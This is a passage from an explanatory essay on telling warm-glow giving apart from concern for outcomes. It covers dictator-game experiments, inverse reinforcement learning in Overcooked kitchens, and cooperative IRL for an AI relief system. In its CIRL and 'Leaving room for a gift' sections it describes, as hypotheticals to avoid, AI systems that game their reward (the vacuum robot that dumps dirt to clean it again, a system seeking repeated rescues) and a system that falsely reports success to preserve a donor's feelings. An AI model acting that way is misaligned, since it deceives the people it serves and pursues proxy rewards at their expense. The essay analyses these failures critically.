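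The researchers warn that their estimates are a better guide to giving for other humanitarian causes than to gifts to a donor's old university, for example. An experimenter could use this design to test the effect of scale by having the foundation provide books for one, ten or a hundred children and offering the student a chance to pay for the same children's books. The fall in giving when the foundation provides the books would measure outcome value at each number of children.

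### Changing the price of helping

Mayo tried to separate the motives by varying how much good a gift does. People recruited online received $1 and decided how much to send to a stranger. The experimenter multiplied whatever they sent by a factor μ, which took nine values from 0.2 to 5, so that sending 50 cents could put anything from 10 cents to $2.50 in the stranger's pocket. For each person, Mayo fitted a line,

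amount sent = *b*₀ + *b*₁μ,

and took the constant *b*₀ as giving for warm glow and *b*₁μ as giving for the stranger's benefit. By this measure both motives were significant, and women responded less to the multiplier than men did.

People who care only about results may also send the same amount at every μ. One example is someone whose utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of what they keep and what the stranger receives. The multiplier only adds a constant to that utility, as a tenfold increase in impact did for the donor with logarithmic glow, so the best gift stays the same. Mayo's line would be flat, and the method would count this person's whole gift as warm glow. Someone who wanted equal shares would send 83 cents when μ is 0.2 and 17 cents when it is 5, so *b*₁ would be negative. The difference between men and women could therefore reflect how they value a stranger's gains rather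 than how much warm glow they feel. Understanding was also uneven, since only 65 percent answered one of the two test questions correctly before seeing the explanation.

Korenok and colleagues tested whether any sensible utility function could explain people's choices. In their experiment, 119 dictators each made 18 choices with different starting amounts and token values. In one, the dictator had 40 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 3 points if passed on. In another, the dictator had 17 tokens, each worth 3 points if kept and 1 if passed on, and the recipient started with 11 points.

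Someone might pass 3 tokens in the first case and 8 in the second. The first choice leaves this person with 37 points and the recipient with 9, but passing 4 tokens in the second case would have given them both more points, 39 and 15, with a larger gift. The second choice leaves them with 27 and 19 points, but passing 9 tokens in the first case would have given them 31 and 27, again with a larger gift. No utility function that rises with both payoffs and the gift can explain the two choices together.

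The choices of 66 percent of the dictators contained no such contradiction, so an impure altruist could have made them. Only 40 percent made choices that fit a pure altruist. The gap supports warm glow, though less than it seems to, because the impure altruist's utility function adds warm glow to the pure altruist's and so can never fit fewer people. Most of the dictators who contradicted themselves did so only slightly.

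### Motives hidden in a split

Economists call much of this behaviour altruism, but giving away part of a fixed sum also narrows the gap between giver and receiver. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, argue that the standard dictator game therefore can't separate concern for others from dislike of inequality. Other choices can separate the two motives. Suppose a person gets 2 points either way and decides whether a stranger gets 4 or 5. Someone who wants the stranger to do well picks 5, and someone who dislikes inequality picks 4.

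Their experiment gave 73 students many random choices between two such allocations, with payoffs from 1 to 5 points. The researchers compared 526 formulas for how people might value the results. The best one had separate weights for the chooser's own points, the other person's points, being behind and being ahead. It also allowed each kind of value to grow faster or slower than the points.

The students' average weights were 0.68 on their own points, 0.05 on the other person's points, and 0.26 against being ahead. Much of what looks like generosity in a simple split may be discomfort at having more than someone else. A third of the students had a negative weight on the other person's points. The 30 students for whom Stanley and colleagues calculated a ratio weighted their own points about nine times as heavily as the other person's. A few extreme cases seem to inflate that figure, because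 the average share of weight on one's own points was 0.755, or about three to one.

One result conflicts with scope insensitivity. The value of the other person's gains rose with an exponent of about 1.34, so a gain of 4 points counted more than six times as much as a gain of 1. These were small numbers of points for one person, shown side by side, and the students received course credit for taking part. Still, people evidently can take small quantities into account when they can see and compare them.

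The inferred motives also depend on the formula. When the researchers allowed two formulas instead of one, 37 of the 73 students were better fitted by the second, which treats payoffs as gains or losses from a midpoint. Stanley and colleagues warn that if a formula leaves out a motive, the weights on the motives it includes may reflect the missing one. Their own formulas leave out self-image, and therefore warm glow. A student who picks the generous option because they enjoy being a generous person would probably appear to care about the other person's points, or to dislike being ahead.

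The students also predicted one another's choices. At first they expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the opposite was true. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that a learner must borrow some assumptions, and one that borrows people's assumptions about what others want may also borrow mistakes like this one.

### Passing onions across a bridge

Dictator games consist of single choices. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) instead applied inverse reinforcement learning to sequences of actions by real people playing a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. The player controls a cook who has 60 seconds to make onion soup and earns 10 points for each bowl delivered. A computer-controlled cook in the other half of the kitchen has to walk much further for onions. Whenever it passes the small bridge between the two halves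 empty-handed, it calls for help. The player can help by putting an onion on the bridge, but this leaves less time for their own soup.

The 300 players were Americans who identified as White or Latino. In the first round, the Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and the White players shared 0.14. The variation within each group was larger than that gap, and a model that also included gender, age and politics explained only 8 percent of the differences between players.

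The researchers cut the recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. The onion went to the bridge in 476 of these. For each group, the researchers trained a neural network to find a reward function that would lead an agent to behave like that group's players. The reward could depend on 18 numbers describing the kitchen, including whether an onion lay on the bridge and whether the other cook was holding one. The function learned from Latino players gave higher values to both of these features.

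The data can't support reading the value of an onion on the bridge as warm glow and the value of an onion in the other cook's hands as outcome value, although the first is a trace of the act of giving and the second is closer to the outcome. Each sequence stops when the onion reaches the bridge, before the other cook could pick it up, so the learner had no data on what happened to that gift. Any onion the other cook holds in these sequences must have come from an earlier gift or from that cook's own store. Longer sequences would have helped, especially if the other cook had sometimes ignored the onions on the bridge, or if a third cook had sometimes kept the bridge stocked.

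Oliveira and colleagues also applied the two reward functions to six new kitchens. In all six, the function learned from Latino players assigned sharing a higher value, relative to cooking, than the other function did. The difference between the two functions therefore carries over to new layouts, but the researchers report no human play in those kitchens, so the result doesn't show that players would behave as the functions predict.

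### Watching agents change partners

A learner that can't control the probability that help arrives may still be able to watch the same person work with different people. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove that such observations can be enough to recover both what agents want for themselves and how much they care about their partners.

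In their model, each agent *i* has its own reward *r*ᵢ and a weight λᵢ on everyone else's. In a group of *n* agents, its total reward is

*R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ) + (λᵢ / (*n* − 1)) Σ *r*ₖ(*s*, *a*ₖ),

where *s* is the state, *a*ᵢ is the agent's action and the sum runs over its partners *k*. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative λ will pay to make others worse off. With λ = 1, the agent cares as much about its partners' average reward as about its own. (In Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm's model, λ weighted results that others produce. Here it weights other agents' rewards.)

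Watching one group is not enough to identify each agent's reward, even for a learner that knows every λ. The learner can shift reward between an action and the states that follow it without changing the predicted behaviour, as in the single-agent case. Watching a second group helps because an agent's partners are part of its environment. Even in the same kitchen, a cook whose partner fetches onions faces different consequences from one whose partner blocks the stove.

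The theorem concerns *n* + 1 agents who play in groups of *n*, with each agent observed in two different groups. For every agent, the learner builds a matrix from *I* − γT for the two groups, where T now contains the transition probabilities that the agent faces given how its partners behave. Rolland and colleagues used the same matrix for two environments, and they also required its rank to be 2|*S*| − 1, where |*S*| is the number of states. The theorem guarantees that the learner can recover each λ exactly, and each agent's own reward up to a constant, only if every agent's matrix meets this condition.

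Suppose the learner gets a cook's λ wrong and compensates by changing the cook's own reward. The correction would have to cancel the partner's contribution in every state. But a different partner has different rewards and behaves differently, so a correction that works in one group fails in the other. Changing the partners' rewards doesn't work either, because the learner has also watched each partner in two groups.

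The result depends on strong assumptions. The agents must know one another's rewards and choose by the noisy-choice rule, each taking the others' behaviour into account. The learner must know β and the agents' exact behaviour. The partners' rewards must vary between states, because nobody could tell how much a cook cares about a partner who is indifferent to everything. Each agent's λ must also stay the same whoever its partner is. People easily break this last assumption. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, players whose computer partner had shared onions with them in the second round shared more in the third, while players whose partner had shared nothing did not.

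### A kitchen with unfriendly cooks

Real data will rarely satisfy the theorem exactly, so Villin and Dimitrakakis designed a method that first estimates the agents' behaviour and then looks for rewards under which that behaviour is nearly optimal. They tested it in a kitchen also modelled on *Overcooked*, with 3,420 states and three simulated cooks who worked in pairs. One cook got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. All had a λ between −0.25 and 0, so they were indifferent or slightly hostile to their partners.

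The learner received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. The researchers then replaced one cook with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards, and set the partner's λ to a range of values from hostile to helpful. If the learner had inferred the remaining cook's rewards correctly, that cook should do as well with this partner as with one that used the true rewards. The last column of the table shows how far the cook fell short of that standard, and lower figures are better throughout the table.

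| Method | Error in λ | Error in the cooks' own rewards | Distance from the ideal partner's actions | Error in the remaining cook's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Earlier inference method, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | | | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With three pairs, the learner could build a helpful partner even though it had never seen a helpful cook. Raising the AI's λ under the earlier method did not benefit the other cook and sometimes left it worse off, because the AI was trying to help with the wrong goals.

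Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, chose actions closer to the ideal partner's than either method that saw only one pair did, yet the remaining cook did worst with it. An imitator of unfriendly cooks can make mostly the same moves as a good partner and still get in the way at important moments. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation because a copy has no λ to increase, but neither does a language model that has only learned to reproduce people's answers.

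The simulated cooks obeyed the model's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. More data from other pairings isn't always essential. In a separate test on random three-player games, another method from the paper estimated λ with an error of 0.059 using one group and 0.040 using several, compared with 1 for random guessing.

For studying warm glow, the model's main gap is that λ measures only concern for other players. Suppose a cook gets 2 points of pleasure from handing over an onion and doesn't care what happens to the partner. That pleasure depends only on the state and the cook's own action, so it counts as part of the cook's own reward, *r*ᵢ, like the pleasure of cooking, and λ is correctly zero. Concern for anyone outside the game is also part of *r*ᵢ. If the cooks were putting nets over oil ponds to protect birds, the birds would not be players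 with rewards of their own, so *r*ᵢ would include both a cook's wish to see them live and any glow from having saved them. The learner could still distinguish the two by comparing the reward for the act with the reward for the state that follows, but λ would be zero whether a cook cared only about the birds or only about the glow.

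## What a learner should do with warm glow once it is found

A learner that has watched a donor in enough different situations may be able to estimate warm glow and outcome value separately. Suppose it finds that paying for a relief programme gives the donor a warm glow worth $200, and that the donor values the result at $1 for each family helped, whoever helps them. A flood then leaves 100 families without clean water. The donor could help all of them by buying $150 worth of filters. An AI system that has learned the donor's values could instead run the programme with a grant that lapses if nobody uses it, and would help *N* families.

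If the system does nothing, the donor buys the filters and comes out ahead by $150 (200 + 100 − 150). If the system acts first, the donor keeps the money, doesn't get the glow, and values the result at *N* dollars. The system's decision depends on how it treats the glow. The table shows the value of each course of action by the standard the system uses.

| What the system does with the glow | Donor buys the filters | System runs the programme | When the system steps in |
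|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the donor's reward as its own | $100 | $200 + *N* | Always |
| Counts the glow as part of the donor's welfare | $150 | *N* | When it can reach more than 150 families |
| Acts on outcome value alone | $100 | *N* | When it can reach more than 100 families |

### Copying a reward and serving it

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a machine should not simply adopt the reward function that inverse reinforcement learning produces. A robot can learn that people want coffee by watching them in the morning, but a robot that then seeks coffee for itself is no use to them. The robot should have one fixed aim, to maximise the human's reward, and should get better at it as it learns what the human wants.

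With warm glow the mistake is harder to spot, because a machine rewarded for helping sounds like a success. A system that has adopted the donor's reward gets $200 for acting, however many families it reaches. It would take the programme away from the donor even if its own filters didn't work, because it gets only $100 when the donor succeeds. It would also gain whenever the families lost their water again and needed another rescue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a textbook example with the same flaw, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

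They describe the alternative as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows a parameter θ that describes what they want, while the robot starts with only a rough idea of it. At each step both of them act, and both receive the same reward,

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ),

where *s* is the state, *a*ᴴ is the human's action and *a*ᴿ is the robot's. Because both actions appear in the formula, the reward can include $200 when the donor buys the filters and nothing extra when the system hands them out. The system then has a reason to let the donor enjoy helping, and none to seek the role for itself.

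The game also changes how a learner should interpret a gift. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but someone who knows that a robot is watching may do better by giving up a little reward to show what they want. In one example, a person makes two office items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to them, slightly more than the 1 they get from one of each. But if they make two paperclips, the robot can't tell how strong the preference is and will make 90 more, worth 46.8. If they make one of each, the robot can infer that they are nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

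A donor might likewise buy filters that the system was already going to hand out, to show the system that flood victims matter. A learner that ignored this possibility would attribute the gift to warm glow.

This framework has no rule for disregarding part of the human's reward, so the designers of a system that acts on outcome value alone must themselves judge that the glow should not count. The framework also includes only one human, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending it to groups whose members have competing aims. The relief programme needs such an extension because the flooded families have so far counted only through the dollar of value that the donor attaches to each of them.

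### Adding up the donor and the families

Suppose clean water is worth $500 to each family. If the donor buys filters for all 100, the donor gets $150 of value and the families get $50,000, for a total of $50,150. If the system reaches the same 100 families, the total is $50,100, and if it reaches 101, the total is $50,601. A system that served only the donor would have passed up the chance to help as many as 50 more families in order to preserve the donor's glow. When the families' benefit is also counted, the glow affects the choice only if the system can't help even one more family.

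With many givers, though, the glow could dominate the calculation. If 1,000 people each got $200 of glow from a token gift, the total of $200,000 would be four times what the water was worth to the families. Economists disagree about whether such satisfaction belongs in a measure of social welfare.

Diamond (2006), in *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods*, makes the choice explicit. Each person adds to social welfare the amount

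*u*(*c*) − *a* + *v*(*G*) + *h*·*w*(*g*),

where *u*(*c*) is the utility of their own consumption, *a* is the burden of their work, *v*(*G*) is the value they place on the total supply of a public good and *w*(*g*) is the warm glow from their own gift. People behave as though *h* were 1. A policymaker may still set it to 0, because a formula that describes what people do need not define what is good for society.

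The main argument for setting *h* to 1 is that policy should respect the preferences people act on. Bishop regards warm glow as a genuine economic value and would measure a donor's gain by the most they would pay for the opportunity to give. If nobody else will help the families, that opportunity is worth $150 to the donor on top of the price of the filters. But Bishop warns that the glow may depend on how people pay, and suspects that paying taxes could even reduce their satisfaction. If a system deducted $150 from the donor's account, the donor might not still get $200 of glow.

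Kaplow (2024), in *Optimal Income Taxation and Charitable Giving*, also counts the glow, and notes that in a simple model it is then never optimal for the government to supply the good itself, because donors with a large enough subsidy can supply it and enjoy giving as well. The relief system would therefore spend its grant on subsidising the donor. How well this works depends on whether the glow comes from the whole gift or only from the donor's share, which Kaplow also distinguishes. If it comes from the whole gift, the system could pay $149 of the $150 and the donor would get $200 of glow for a dollar. If it comes only from the donor's share, the same subsidy would leave hardly any glow.

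Other economists would exclude values that come from warm glow, and Bishop counts Diamond and Hausman among them. In *Contingent Valuation* (1994), Diamond and Hausman concluded that the survey methods of the time were unsuitable for benefit-cost analysis, partly because no survey they knew of had passed the adding-up test. A learner that followed them would not use the amounts stated in such surveys as prices.

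In the later paper, Diamond remarks that giving people warm glows does not seem a good use of resources. That is only an intuition, but there are arguments for it. People also get satisfaction from voting, campaigning and persuading others to give. A calculation that includes only the glow of donating will favour donations over public programmes, simply because it ignores the satisfaction of people who campaigned for the programmes. Diamond thinks that counting none of these feelings may for now be more accurate than counting some of them.

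Another problem is double counting, which Hammond raised about altruism in 1978 and Diamond applies to warm glow. A measure of social welfare already includes what the families gain from clean water. If donors feel good because the families gain, adding the donors' feelings seems to count the same gain again. Kaplow replies that the donor and the recipient are distinct people who both benefit, and asks which of them is not supposed to count.

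The objection is stronger against outcome value than against warm glow. The donor's dollar per family expresses concern for the families' welfare, which the $500 already covers. If a million sympathetic strangers each added a dollar, one family's water would be worth over a million dollars, compared with $500 for a family nobody had heard of. Warm glow is a private pleasure, like that of a good meal, and isn't counted elsewhere in the sum. A system that accepted the objection might therefore keep the glow and drop the donor's concern for the families, the reverse of acting on outcome value alone. If only people's welfare enters the sum, dropping such concern would leave out the birds in the oil ponds, because they can count only through people's concern for them.

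Leaving out the glow can also make generosity look like a loss to the donor. When *h* is 0, the formula still includes the consumption the donor gives up, so buying the filters appears to leave the donor 150 − 100, or $50, worse off. A system that judged the gift by this measure of the donor's welfare would try to prevent it, even though the donor wanted to make it. Kaplow instead assumes that someone who freely gives away a dollar gains at least as much from giving it as from spending it on themselves.

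### Leaving room for a gift

Even a designer who wants to count the glow has to find out whether it is a pleasure. The learner's $200 is the difference between how the donor feels after giving and after keeping the money. Diamond notes that some of what economists call warm glow may be relief from social pressure. Suppose an appeal for flood victims makes the donor feel $200 worse, and giving removes that discomfort. The donor still buys the filters, but ends up at $100 − $150 = −$50. If the system had reached the 100 families before anyone launched an appeal, the donor would have been at +$100.

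Leaving room for this donor to help would not benefit them. Choices between giving and keeping can't show this, but the donor's willingness to be asked might, as with guilt.

A donor who does enjoy giving may stop enjoying it on learning that the system held back a grant to let them feel useful. Diamond similarly finds it hard to believe that anyone would be happy that a government had provided too little of a public good so that they could donate. If Elster is right that donors must believe they act purely for others, even mentioning the glow could spoil it. A system that aimed only at the feeling would therefore have a reason to keep secrets and to report success falsely after thieves had taken the filters, whereas one that served the donor's wish to have actually helped would have to tell the truth.

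Leaving people free to give is simpler than arranging opportunities for them to enjoy giving. Diamond would not count warm glow when setting a subsidy, but accepts that denying people the ability to donate can be seen as violating a basic freedom. On that view, the system would run the programme whenever doing so would reach more families, and let the donor add to it.

### Whether flat answers are mistakes

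A system that acts only on outcome value still needs an estimate of that value, and answers that ignore scale give a strange one. Treating the Atlanta answers as prices and adding them across programmes implies that saving 4,000 birds is worth more than saving 200,000. One view is that such answers are mistakes that people would reject if they saw the numbers side by side. This fits the attitude reading, and people do almost always offer more for larger quantities when they see them together.

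A learner that accepted this view would treat flat answers as poor measurements and ask again in a better way. Baron and Greene's *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation* sides with the critics of these surveys but suggests that methods from decision analysis could improve the surveys.

The opposing view is that no sum is the correct price for saving 2,000 birds, so a shopper who wrote $80 did not give a wrong answer. Shoppers could be inconsistent only if they gave several answers, and the experiment collected one from each. Offers also could not keep rising in proportion to the number of birds. At 4 cents a bird, a household that offered $80 for 2,000 birds would owe $340,000 a year for the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl. If offers have to level off somewhere, it is hard to say where a reasonable person's offers should do so.

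Limited income explains why offers level off eventually, but it doesn't explain well why they rise only from $80 to $88. It also doesn't affect a choice between two plans with the same price, since a household that can't spend $8,000 on birds can still prefer the plan that saves more of them. Offering people that choice is therefore a better way to find out whether they are making a mistake about scale than asking again how much they would pay.

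People may also reasonably care about their own conduct. Someone who visits a sick friend is not making a mistake, even if a hired visitor would be more entertaining. A donor who wants to do their share may offer $80 for either plan and stand by that answer after seeing both numbers. A learner that multiplied the donor's $80 by a hundred would replace the donor's values with its designers' view of what those values should be. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone can't show that the donor's answer was a bias, so the correction would rest on an assumption the donor might reject. On this view, the learner should leave the answers as they are and ask before extending them to new decisions.

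The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. How much a person would pay doesn't show how they want a relief system to spend its budget. A donor who would give $80 to either plan may still want the system to choose the one that saves more. The system can ask the donor directly which plan it should choose, showing how many each would save and that both cost the same. Most people would probably choose the plan that saves more. Their earlier answers would then need no correction, because they were only about what the donors themselves would give.

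Some donors may still prefer the smaller programme, perhaps because they can fund it themselves. The system then has no good reason to say they have misunderstood their own values. If the system serves the families too, it can still run the larger programme, because the additional families also want clean water.
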